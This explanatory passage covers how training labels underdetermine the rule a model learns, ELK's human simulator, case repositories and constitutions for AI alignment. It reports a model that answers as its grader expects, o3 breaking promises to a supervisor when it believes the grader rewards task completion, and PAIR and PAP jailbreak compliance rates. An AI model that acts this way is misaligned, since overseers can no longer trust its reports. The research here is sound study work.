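In this example, a rule assigns one of the two labels to each of the eight combinations, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules. The agreed labels settle two combinations and leave six open, so 2^6, or 64, rules fit the data perfectly. These include Faye's, Max's and Bea's rules, as well as a rule that requires all three features and a rule that requires at least one. They also include odd ones, such as a rule that only successful lies and jokes are deceptive.

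A million more examples of successful lies and plain truths would not eliminate any of the 64 surviving rules. Counting the rules doesn't help either, because for each open combination, 32 of them give one label and 32 give the other. A system trained on these data will still label the joke, but its answer will be determined by something other than the labels, such as its earlier training, its design or a tendency to learn simple rules first.

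Developers who keep the disputed items often train on the majority label. In the example, this produces the rule that a statement is deceptive if it has at least two of the three features. No annotator holds that rule. Breyer similarly feared that bargaining over criminal sentences would produce a list that matched nobody's view.

The majority rule is a decent compromise if the aim is to overrule people as rarely as possible. It differs from each annotator's rule on only two of the eight combinations, while any two annotators differ from each other on four. But it has no rationale from which anyone could work out whether a seller can deceive by staying silent, whereas Max can work out an answer from his reasons for caring about intent.

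### When labels record what people could see

Even if Faye were the only annotator, it would be unclear what a system trained on her labels had learned. She can't directly observe whether a statement about a car's history is false, so she judges from the service records. The system might learn to detect false statements, or it might learn to predict what Faye would conclude. The two would give different labels only when something fools her, such as a forged record.

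*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this difficulty with an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. If a thief is going to put a fake image in front of the camera, the predictor must contain information about the tampering to get the video right. The developers then add a reporter, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and train it on simple scenes in which people can tell what happened.

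At least two kinds of reporter would fit those labels. A direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into an answer. A human simulator works out what a person who saw the video and the actions would conclude. They give the same answer about every scene that people judge correctly, so neither fits the training data better. If a thief steals the diamond in a way that people can't detect, the direct translator will report the theft, but the human simulator will report that the diamond is safe.

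Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator. If forged records fooled Faye about 3 statements out of 1,000, a system that always reported the truth would disagree with 3 of her labels, while one that predicted her conclusions could match all 1,000.

Christiano and colleagues considered several remedies and found a possible failure for each. For example, one person could tamper with the vault and label the scene herself, since she knows what she did. A reporter that imitated an ordinary observer would then get some labels wrong. One that imitated an extremely thorough observer, who checked for every trick a human might think of, would get them right but still miss a trick that relied on physics unknown to humans.

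Another proposal is to favor simple reporters. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only something like a dictionary. However, the dictionary may have to grow as the predictor becomes more complicated, while the model of human reasoning doesn't.

Christiano and colleagues rejected a method if they could describe even one plausible situation in which it would fail, so these failures show only that the methods aren't guaranteed to work. The methods could still work in most situations. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If evaluators make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, a training method that depends only on a system's behavior can't be guaranteed to produce an honest system instead of one that predicts the evaluators' judgments.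 The theorem doesn't establish how likely that failure is, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine a system's internal workings.

Unlike the used-car example, the vault involves only questions with clear answers, because Christiano and colleagues set borderline cases aside. Better evidence can correct a label that rests on a false belief, so Faye would change hers if she found out that a record was forged. But it can't make three people's concepts the same. Max could learn everything about the honest mistake and still not call it deceptive, because his disagreement with Faye isn't about what happened.

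### When the system's categories differ from ours

A system may also divide up the world differently from the people who label its data, which Christiano and colleagues call an ontology mismatch. In a mild case, people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor tracks what is at every point in space. The reporter can translate easily by finding the diamond's position and checking which human category it falls into. Translation would be much harder if a system predicted what people do using principles that never referred to any individual's beliefs, because it might contain nothing that corresponds to Bea's question about what the buyer believes.

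Unanimous labels don't settle which translation people had in mind, even if they all share a concept. Suppose Faye and Bea adopt Max's view, so that all three annotators ask only whether the seller meant to mislead. The system has no category for intentions, but it has one for statements that contradict what the seller has said elsewhere and another for statements that earn him money if the buyer believes them. In the training data, all the deceptive statements belong to both categories and the rest belong to neither, so the system could match "deceptive" to either.

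A father selling his car tells the buyer that he made a dent himself, although he told his insurer that his son made it. He wants to protect his son, even though the admission lowers the price. The annotators would all call his statement deceptive. A system that had learned to apply the label to statements that contradict the speaker's other statements would agree with them, but one that had learned to apply it to statements that profit the speaker would not. The developer could add this case to the training data, but she may not know what other categories the system has.

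According to *core assumptions of elk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the problem is solvable only if the human concept is also a natural one for the system. Otherwise, nothing natural would distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. This may be too pessimistic, since a long, awkward translation can still be correct, though training is probably less likely to find one. Friedl and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that the system and its evaluators have the same variables. They ask what an honest answer would mean if a human category matched nothing in the system's model of the world.

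### Models that fit the same data and behave differently

The 64 rules show what could happen, not what real systems do. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a language model chooses a crew for a trading voyage in an invented world. The model could hire the cheapest crew, or it could follow a charter that sets requirements for skill and recent work and gives priority to crews who have had fewer voyages. Both rules pick the same crew in all 8,192 training examples.

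Before this training, one copy of the model had trained on 190 million tokens (pieces of words) from documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another had trained on the same number from documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. The researchers then tested both copies on voyages where the rules conflict. The copy trained on the charter documents chose the charter's crew 90% of the time, while the copy trained on the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The shared examples fitted both rules, so the earlier documents determined which rule each copy followed.

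The training method matters too. In another model, charter documents raised the rate of following the charter by 34 percentage points when the model then learned to imitate the ambiguous examples. The increase was only 8 points when the model instead learned by trial and error, with rewards for correct choices and no written reasoning.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had earlier reported a similar result in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a model on documents that explained a preference for cheeses such as cream cheese over Brie. For the first copy, the explanation was that people should prefer affordable things, and for the second, that they should prefer American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transportation, and the second took more pro-American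 political positions.

Baines and colleagues repeated this experiment as closely as they could on six models. They tested whether the documents and the cheese conversations together had a larger effect than their separate effects would predict. They found a clear extra effect in six of twelve comparisons, a marginal one in another and no reliable one in the remaining five. The same labels can therefore lead to different rules, but a developer can't count on a written reason to determine which rule a model learns.

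Models trained on the same documents can still differ. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as how far apart two of them are. The models never received the cities' coordinates. They differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training data. Each model then learned a new task: calculating the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each training example for this task, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere.

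On new examples of that kind, the median model was right 89% of the time. When the four cities came from both groups, the models' best accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Of the 278 models, 216 scored below about 20%, so most seem to have found no general rule, rather than a different but coherent one.

Yang and Park also tried to transfer the skill from one of the best models to two poor ones. Training the poor models to imitate the better model's outputs left their accuracy on mixed groups very low, at about 7% in Yang and Park's example. Training them to imitate its internal representations of cities raised their accuracy to 28% and 27%. This supports the idea that two systems can behave almost identically on familiar inputs but organize the same facts differently, in ways that affect their later performance.

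Something like the human simulator has also appeared in a large model. A system that does what its developers want and one that does whatever its grader rewards behave the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told the two apart by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training, all before any safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders preferred finishing the task.

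The model then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. Late in training, it broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. Earlier in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The later model's honesty apparently depended much more on which behavior it expected the grader to reward.

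A particular model and dataset may reliably lead to the same rule even if the labels would fit others, and these experiments don't rule that out. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied models that start to misbehave in many areas after training on a narrow set of bad examples. They varied the learning schedule on one such set to look for versions of the model that fitted it equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples.

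Models may also differ most where training examples are scarce. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared language models that differed only in their random seeds. The models' predictions became similar faster and more reliably for common words than for rare ones. If honest mistakes and misleading truths are rare in the training data, their labels may also vary with the random seed.

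### Four policies for the disputed combinations

A developer who has only the agreed labels must decide how the system should treat cases without them. The table compares how four policies would handle the honest mistake, assuming she can describe every statement by the three features.

| Policy | Label for the honest mistake | New labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only where all surviving rules agree | None | None |
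| Ask people about cases that separate the rules | Depends on whom she asks | Up to six from each person |
| Model each annotator | Deceptive for Faye and Bea, not for Max | Up to 18 in total |
| Adopt the best justification, if that is Max's | Not deceptive | None |

### Answering only where the rules agree

The most cautious policy is to label only the types of statement on which the annotators agreed. In the example, the system would label successful lies and plain truths and decline to label the other six combinations.

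The share of statements the system can label depends on how often the features are all present or all absent. If 95% of real statements are successful lies or plain truths, it can label 95% of them. If each of the three features is present half the time, independently of the others, it can label only a quarter. With ten features, under the same assumption, it could label only 2 of the 1,024 combinations, or about 0.2% of statements. Sellers might also learn that the system never flags misleading truths and start using more of them.

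The developer can make the system answer more often by considering fewer rules, but this is risky. If she considers only Faye's and Max's rules, the system can label four combinations instead of two, because both rules also count the failed lie as deceptive and the misunderstanding as not deceptive. Bea would reject both new labels. The developer has no new evidence for them, and has only left out Bea's rule, which would have kept the system from answering in those two cases.

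Even the full list of 256 rules may be too short. A stage magician's patter can be false, meant to mislead and believed, so all 64 surviving rules count it as deceptive, and a system that considered only those three features would label it that way without flagging any uncertainty. Yet all three annotators might say it isn't deceptive, because the audience came to be fooled. If the developer adds the listener's consent as a fourth feature, there are 16 combinations of features and 65,536 possible rules. The labels from the car sales, where nobody had agreed to be fooled, rule out all but 16,384 of these, and half of the remaining rules don't count the magician's patter as deceptive.

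### Asking about the cases that separate the rules

The developer could instead ask someone about the open combinations. Each answer eliminates half of the remaining rules, so six answers reduce 64 rules to one. If she is sure that the right rule is Faye's, Max's or Bea's, she needs only two answers, about the failed lie and the honest mistake. Both are deceptive under Faye's rule, only the failed lie is under Max's, and only the honest mistake is under Bea's. If the person she asks thinks neither is deceptive, none of the three rules is right.

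She could also assume that adding one of the three features never makes a statement less deceptive, which reduces the 64 rules to 18. If somebody then tells her that the joke is deceptive, the failed lie and the honest mistake must be deceptive too, because each has the joke's only feature and one more. But the agreed labels don't test her assumption, so she needs some other reason to believe it.

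A few of these cases can change a model's behavior a great deal. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of their 8,192 ambiguous voyages (2%) with voyages on which the rules conflict and the correct answer went against the earlier documents. The copy with the charter documents then chose the charter's crew 13% of the time, down from 90%, and the copy with the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%. This helps a developer who knows which rule she wants, but it also means that a few careless or malicious labels could do a lot of damage.

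Choosing whom to ask is often a bigger problem than the number of questions. Faye, Max and Bea would give three different sets of answers. The developer would learn each person's rule, but she would still have to decide which rule the system should follow.

People also can't answer questions about cases that fool them. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes two scenes in the vault that look identical, although in one a thief has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. A human simulator has to give the same answer about both, so the pair could distinguish it from a direct translator. But to label the scenes correctly, somebody would need another way to find out where the diamond is. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that aims to please its grader may also give the answers the grader wants on any new training cases.

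### Modeling each annotator

Another option is to train the system to predict each annotator's label separately. It would predict that Faye and Bea would call the honest mistake deceptive and Max would not. A user who cares mainly about sellers' intentions could then rely on the predictions for Max. This approach keeps information that majority voting throws away, and people's labeling habits seem steady enough to make it feasible.

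It doesn't get around the shortage of labels, however. All three annotators gave the same labels to the successful lies and plain truths, so 64 rules are still possible for each annotator. To find out which rule each one uses, the developer may need all three to label all six open combinations. The predictions will also include the annotators' mistakes, because a system that predicts what Faye would say about a car with forged records is a human simulator by design.

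In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this by attaching a description of the evaluator to each training example. When they later used the model, they described a better evaluator than any in the training data. In one experiment, they trained a model on political writing from four slanted viewpoints, two progressive and two conservative, each correctly described. They then asked it to write for an unbiased evaluator.

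An automated judge rated this model even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the descriptions and 49.4% for one trained with the descriptions shuffled. The original model, which had never trained on the slanted writing, scored 82.0%, so the descriptions reversed less than half of the drop.

In the other experiment, models judged whether a user's answers to simple addition problems were correct, and the training rewarded them for agreeing with users who were wrong. With descriptions of how easily each evaluator was swayed, the models accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% without them. The 21.6% figure is an average of nine runs, six in which the method worked well and three in which it failed.

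Predicting each annotator's label also doesn't determine what the system should do. If it must either publish or block a seller's advertisement, somebody has to decide whose label counts or go back to majority voting.

### Adopting the best justification

The developer could also pick the rationale she finds most convincing and apply it everywhere. She might side with Max because she thinks deception is wrong because it is an attempt to manipulate another person's beliefs. This settles all eight combinations without new labels. It also gives her a starting point for cases the three features don't describe, such as the seller who stays silent.

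Her choice resembles Dworkin's method of looking for the principle that fits past decisions and shows them in their best light. In this example, all 64 rules fit the labels perfectly, so she has to choose by moral judgment alone. If she chooses Max's rule, Faye and Bea will each disagree with the system about four of the eight combinations, twice as many as under majority voting. They might reasonably ask why a developer's view of deception should prevail over theirs.

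She also has to get the system to learn the justification, and explaining it may not be enough. Baines and colleagues gave a model documents about all seven clauses of the charter they used, then trained it on examples that demonstrated only five. It followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not seen the documents. In a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

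The developer also can't find out which rule the system follows by asking it. After the 164 opposing examples, the model with the charter documents usually didn't choose the charter's crew when the rules conflicted, but in conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

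## AI alignment methods built on agreed cases

Some researchers want to guide AI systems with collections of judged cases, much as common-law courts use precedent. They hope that people who disagree on a theory of good legal advice, for example, can still agree on how a chatbot should answer a particular question. A developer who takes this approach, called case-based alignment, has to decide which cases to collect, whose verdicts to record and how a system should apply them to new cases.

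### Building a case repository

*Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to build a collection of cases and tries out parts of the method on legal advice. The work received funding from OpenAI.

They began by gathering 33 seed cases, which are questions someone might ask a chatbot. Many came from a Reddit forum for legal questions. In one, the owner of a mobile game company with millions of American users explains that the games are free but the company runs advertisements and sells user data, and asks what the company's legal strategy should be.

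Next, Feng and colleagues held six online workshops in which 20 legal experts, most of them practicing lawyers, identified the features that matter. The experts considered five kinds of answer to each question: a warning that the question may break the chatbot's rules, a refusal that recommends a professional, general advice, a specific answer that cites facts, and a follow-up question. They discussed which of these would be appropriate and what that depended on. For the game company, it depended on where the company operates, what data it collects, whether its advertisers also collect data, whether children play the games, and how the terms of service are worded. Feng and colleagues call such features key dimensions.

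GPT-4 then wrote variants of the seed cases along each dimension. For the dimension about advertisers, it wrote three versions of the owner's question: one in which the advertisers collect no data, one in which they collect it but keep it to themselves, and one in which they share it with the company.

In the last step, members of the public each read a case with the five possible answers and rate how appropriate each answer is, how likely it is to harm the reader, and how likely it is to harm other people who ask the same thing. They can also correct variants that make no sense or leave out something important.

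An AI system that receives a new question could look up similar cases in a repository and give the kind of answer people rated well. If it found no close precedent, the question could go into the repository for people to judge. Different communities could keep their own repositories, and developers could use the same one with several models. Feng and colleagues described these uses but did not test whether a repository improves a model's answers.

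Like the pairs of stories that Cushman and colleagues used, the variants change one feature at a time. If people approve of a specific answer when all the players are adults but not when some are children, the players' age evidently matters to them. But the ratings don't show why. One person may think children's privacy law is too complicated for a chatbot, and another that a chatbot shouldn't help anyone make money from children's data. The two would probably disagree if the owner asked about a simple and clearly legal way to sell such data.

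Feng and colleagues expect that cases will make poor precedents if they lack important details or if nobody feels strongly about them. That is sensible, but developers should keep cases on which people hold firm, opposing views, because those show where agreement ends.

### Case law grounding

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tests whether people and language models match a community's verdicts better when they use its past decisions rather than its written rules.

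1. A program finds the 15 past cases whose wording is closest in meaning to the new one.
2. A person or a language model marks each of these as a precedent or as not applicable, without giving a reason.
3. The most common decision among the precedents becomes the decision in the new case. If there is a tie, the precedent closest to the new case settles it.

Suppose someone has to decide whether to remove a comment that advertises a chat group for a game. She marks five of the 15 past comments as precedents. Moderators removed three of those and kept two, so the procedure removes the new comment, even if she would have kept it.

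Chen and Zhang used two tasks. In the first, 35 Reddit users decided whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit communities, and an answer was correct if it matched the moderators' actual decision. In the second, 60 people from a survey platform rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, and the correct answer was a particular group's average rating, rounded to a whole number. Some participants used precedents, and others used the community's published rules or the original rating guidelines. The language model was GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have long since surpassed.

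The table gives the gain in accuracy from using precedents instead of rules, in percentage points.

| Community or group | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments about games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Reddit comments about the coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Reddit comments about personal conflicts | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Toxicity, for people who have seen toxic posts but not been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
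| Toxicity, for people who have been targets | 19.1 | 20.8 |

These are large gains from small samples. Each participant judged ten cases, and all the participants who judged coronavirus comments saw the same ten.

Participants who used precedents also gave their own verdict on each new case, which didn't have to follow the precedents they had marked. In the community about personal conflicts, these verdicts were 20 points more accurate than those of people who had used rules. They were not significantly more accurate in the other four groups, so in most groups precedents helped only when they were binding.

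Past ratings may help for a reason that has little to do with analogy. A person with only the guidelines may recognize that a post is rude but not know whether this group would rate it 2 or 4. Counting the group's past ratings provides that information, even if nobody has thought carefully about which posts are alike. Chen and Zhang's procedure may therefore predict a community's verdicts well without revealing the concept behind them. It also reproduces the community's mistakes, since an answer counts as correct whenever it matches what the moderators did.

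### A newer test of cases against rules

In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared cases and rules as material for safety training. They built on OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Such rules can be too rigid. For example, an instructor might ask for an exercise in which students attack a simple website the instructor set up for them. A model that follows a rule against helping with cyberattacks would probably refuse.

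Jin and colleagues trained two small open models on 500 examples of reasoning about harmful requests. The reasoning cited detailed rules in one version and drew on a short general instruction and a few illustrative cases in the other. The researchers then disguised harmful requests by having another program rewrite them repeatedly (PAIR) or by misrepresenting their purpose (PAP). The table shows how often the models complied.

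| Model and attack | No extra training | Detailed rules | Short instruction with cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, PAIR | 44% | 38% | 30% |
| Llama-3-8B, PAP | 19% | 15% | 12% |
| Deepthought-8B, PAIR | 84% | 80% | 79% |
| Deepthought-8B, PAP | 49% | 40% | 31% |

The models trained with cases also answered more harmless requests than those trained with detailed rules. When Jin and colleagues used cases in reinforcement learning, Llama's compliance rate under the PAIR attack fell to 20%, and it did not refuse more harmless requests than before training.

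However, the models in their comparison that received cases also received much shorter rules, so the cases may have helped, or the detailed rules may have done harm. A third version with the short instruction and no cases would have distinguished these explanations. The results also depended on training. When the researchers only added text to Llama-3-8B's instructions, without training it, compliance under the PAIR attack rose from 44% to 72% with cases and to 78% with detailed rules.

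Jin and colleagues already knew which requests they wanted the models to refuse, and their cases did not come from the public. Their experiment is therefore evidence about how to teach a model a chosen policy, but not about whether cases help people with different values choose a policy.

### Which similarities should count

The idea of a case repository owes a good deal to Sunstein. The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo, in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), sees it as an attempt to give AI systems incompletely theorized agreements to reason from. He finds this promising but thinks the method is missing a crucial part. (He began working with its designers after writing the article.)

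Caputo gives the example of a repository of cases that vary the age of an internet service's users. If people's verdicts change when the users are minors, a model might learn that services should treat minors differently, a principle people could accept for different reasons. But the repository doesn't determine whether age should matter in other kinds of cases. Sunstein's critics raised this problem of relevant similarity, and because of it, developers can't fully predict how a model will extend the verdicts. They could keep adding examples until the model got the distinction right, but they might need a case for almost every situation.

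His other objection is that experts choose the dimensions, so the public can judge only the distinctions that the experts thought of. If lawyers vary the game company's location and its use of data but not how addictive its games are, parents who care most about addiction will never see two cases that differ in that respect.

Caputo proposes that members of the public first discuss and select principles for an AI system to follow. A language model would then write cases that apply each principle in different circumstances. Participants would say which applications fit their understanding of the principle, and could explain why. Cases that involve several principles would go to people who had selected different ones. If they agreed on the answer, the case would become a fixed point from which the system could reason by analogy.

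To see what these fixed points would contain, suppose a manager asks an AI system how to divide a $1,000 bonus between two employees. One participant has chosen the principle that everyone should be treated equally, and another has chosen the principle that people should receive what they have earned through their contribution.

| Case | Equal treatment | Reward for contribution | Fixed point? |
|---|---|---|---|
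| Both did the same amount of work | $500 each | $500 each | Yes |
| Both did the same amount, but one is the manager's friend | $500 each | $500 each | Yes |
| One did three-quarters of the work | $500 each | $750 and $250 | No |

Fixed points are cases in the domain of shared agreement that Williams described for plurality decisions. They can be useful, and here they imply that the system should ignore the friendship. But like the labels for successful lies and plain truths, they fit more than one rule, so by themselves they cannot show whether people share a concept or only a verdict.

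The rejected cases are better for that purpose. If developers kept them too, they could see that these two participants disagree about unequal work and have the system consult someone before dividing such a bonus. Caputo's proposal could accommodate this, since he wants people to deliberate about disagreements as well as agreements.

People who select the same principle may also understand it differently. Caputo's plan would reveal some of these differences, because participants judge applications of their own principle before anyone compares them with supporters of other principles.

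The language model that writes the cases could also make agreement look wider than it is. In *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, Caputo worries that a model will mostly produce examples close to a word's core meaning. People seldom disagree about these, so a developer should also ask the model for cases on which the selected principles conflict. Caputo offers his proposal as a starting point and has not reported testing it.

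### Constitutions and specifications

Developers can also start with written principles and have a model judge most cases. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles called a constitution. A language model drafts answers, criticizes them against these principles and revises them, and developers train it on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and those choices provide the reward for further training. People can read and debate the principles much more easily than thousands of individual ratings.

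The people who choose an AI system's principles may not know how the model will interpret them. Caputo describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers replaced a detailed constitution with a single principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity. The resulting model was better at detecting harmfulness than one trained on human feedback, although more specific principles gave the researchers finer control. The researchers warned that such a general principle is left to the AI system to interpret, and that its interpretation probably depends on the text it learned from and could vary by language and era.

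This difficulty remains when the public chooses the principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how researchers gathered principles through Polis, an online deliberation platform, and trained a model on them. According to Caputo, about 1,000 people took part and produced a constitution of 75 principles, around half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's constitution and was less biased. But two groups of participants strongly disagreed about some proposals, such as whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual preferences, and the majority's choices applied to everyone.

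The participants also agreed only on sentences, without settling what a model should do with them. Americans agreed much less about how to apply democratic principles than about the principles themselves, so a vote on a constitution could seriously overstate agreement about a model's answers. This is why Caputo wants to combine public constitutions with judged cases.

Another remedy is to make the principles less ambiguous. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that courts have safeguards against inconsistent readings, such as appeals, while the usual methods of training AI have none. The paper proposes rewriting rules that interpreters read differently, and giving models instructions that limit how they may interpret a rule. This should help when people want the same thing and have expressed it badly, but it won't settle what a rule should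 require when they disagree about what they want.

OpenAI combines several of these ideas in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the spec contains both background values and explicit rules, and the company revises it in response to experience and feedback. The spec also includes sample conversations with better and worse answers, which show how to apply a rule much as precedents show how to apply a statute.

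OpenAI also uses cases to test its models. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it said it planned to expand a set of difficult test prompts, especially with cases from real use that neither its models nor the Model Spec fully addressed. Such a case can reveal a gap in the rules, but it becomes a precedent only when someone decides what the right answer is and why.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, leaves more to judgment. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, but in most of it Anthropic explains its reasons and asks Claude to weigh them. Where the text is unclear, Anthropic wants Claude to choose the interpretation that makes the document most coherent, considering the wording, the company's explanations and its views about particular cases. This is close to Dworkin's method. It gives Claude a way to approach unforeseen cases, but readers may still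 disagree about which interpretation is most coherent.

### Collecting reasons along with verdicts

Whether developers start from cases or from principles, they would learn more from people's judgments if they also knew the reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected judgments and reasons for 500 short moral scenarios. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each scenario, and they agreed on their verdicts 88% of the time.

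The annotators agreed much less about reasons. When they thought an action was wrong, they chose one or more of ten principles, such as harm, justice and keeping promises. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that two people both chose by the number that at least one of them chose. If one person picks harm and respect and another picks harm and justice, the overlap is one-third. The average overlap was 0.42 on everyday moral questions and 0.27 on questions about whether an excuse releases someone from a duty.

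As in the studies by Hong and colleagues, part of this gap exists because annotators had more reasons than verdicts to choose from. This affects the comparison with AI models less, because people and models chose from the same list. Three leading models of the time (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) matched the majority's verdict on 88% to 89% of the scenarios. Across these three models and four open ones, the average overlap in principles between a person and a model on everyday moral questions was 0.35, slightly lower than the overlap between two people.

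The three leading models overlapped more with one another in the principles they chose (0.69). A developer who asks several models to judge a case should therefore not treat their agreement as agreement among people with very different moral views.

Five annotators cannot represent the public. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries for CoVal, a much broader dataset. Participants ranked several possible responses to each prompt, and rated or wrote criteria for what a good response should do or avoid. According to OpenAI's description of its public-input project, they also explained their rankings, and each reviewed between five and twenty prompts. The company used the results to propose changes to the Model Spec, then adopted some and deferred or rejected others.

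Data like these could help researchers choose which cases to ask about next. Suppose two people both prefer a response that presents both sides of the abortion debate. One thinks a chatbot should stay neutral on controversial subjects, while the other wants an accurate account of a question on which reasonable people differ. A researcher who noticed this could ask them about a vaccine controversy in which the evidence strongly favors one side. If the first person still wanted both sides to get equal space and the second didn't, the researcher would have found a disagreement that the abortion case had hidden.

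Annotators' reasons can also prevent a developer from learning the wrong principle. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot he has "a flurk in my glooben". In one response, the chatbot says it doesn't speak that language and asks him to rephrase in English. In a longer response, it names the two words it doesn't understand and asks what they mean. An annotator preferred the longer response, explaining that the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive. Without that explanation, a developer might conclude that people like detail.

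Bell and colleagues use such explanations to write a constitution. A language model turns each explanation into one or more general principles, a program groups similar principles, and a model summarizes the most typical ones in each group. The researchers then keep the principles that best predict people's preferences. Because ordinary conversations rarely involve serious dangers, they add principles drawn from people's general statements about how AI should behave.

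In a survey, people preferred this constitution to one that a model had inferred from preferences alone. Models trained on the two constitutions performed about equally well on standard tests, although the one trained on Bell and colleagues' version emphasized ethics and safety more. The method makes good use of reasons but merges them into a single list, so a reader of the constitution can't tell which people supported the same verdict for different reasons, or which new case would divide them.

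Asking people for reasons may also change their verdicts. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) criticizes current methods because they record which answer people prefer but not why, and argues that people develop their values partly by putting them into words. If so, someone who has to explain her ranking may reach a different view than she would have given in a quick vote. The paper's annotation study involved only five computer science students, so it provides little evidence of how often this happens. Developers would still have to decide whether they want people's first reactions or their considered opinions.

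### An agreement between AI policy groups

In *Bridging the Gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to disagreements about AI policy. They were concerned about a split between scholars who focus on present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and those who focus on the long-term dangers of much more capable systems. Stix and Maas thought policymakers would take both groups more seriously if the groups worked together. As a precedent, they cited scientists who agreed on concrete goals for limiting missile defenses and helped prepare the way for a 1972 arms control treaty.

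"Bridging the Gap: The Case for an 'Incompletely Theorized Agreement' on AI Policy" recommends such agreements when a theoretical dispute looks unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. Its candidates include norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules for military AI, measures against disinformation, and limits on technology that lets authorities manipulate what people see and believe. People focused on near-term AI issues could support a disinformation law to protect the next election, while people focused on long-term issues could support the same law so that society can make good decisions about advanced AI in the future.

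Stix and Maas acknowledge three limitations, one of which is that such an agreement may be brittle because the parties haven't worked out which cases it covers. Suppose both groups support restrictions on publishing tools for making propaganda, and a company then wants to let anyone download a powerful general-purpose model. Some people who worry about the present power of large companies might welcome the release, while many who fear losing control of advanced AI would object, and their earlier agreement would not help them decide.

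The agreement is also a stopgap. If the groups settle on a policy too soon, they may never have the discussion that would have led both to a better one. Finally, they might agree only on a vague principle, such as that developers should be responsible. Stix and Maas consider this the worst outcome, because the groups would stop debating their principles without gaining a policy. They therefore recommend tying any agreement to specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. They also admit that their proposal assumes AI policy is urgent, which some people would dispute.

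### Designing for lasting disagreement

A stopgap makes most sense if people can eventually settle the larger question. Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025) doubt that they always can. In a paper that compares social progress to sewing a patchwork quilt, they criticize what they call the axiom of rational convergence, the assumption that rational people who talked long enough under ideal conditions would end up with the same ethics. They think much AI alignment work relies on this assumption without stating it.

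The appropriateness framework treats disagreement as normal and aims to manage conflict. Under this framework, AI systems should behave in ways that suit the context, communities should be able to adapt them to local norms, and the systems should change as those norms do. Authority over the systems should be spread among several centers.

Continued disagreement does not prove that people would never converge under ideal conditions. But developers have to release systems under actual conditions, so they need a way to handle disagreement whether or not Leibo and colleagues are right about ideal ones. Case-based methods can fit these researchers' framework well. For example, Chen and Zhang's Reddit communities each had their own precedents, and nobody had to decide which community's standards were best.

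Local precedents are less helpful when one decision affects several communities. If two communities share a website and only one considers a used-car advertisement deceptive, the website can show each community a different page. But if they disagree about whether the seller may advertise there at all, someone needs the authority to choose one community's verdict over the other's. Local control can also preserve injustices within a community, as deference to precedent can in a court. A member treated badly under local norms may need an outside authority that can overrule those norms.
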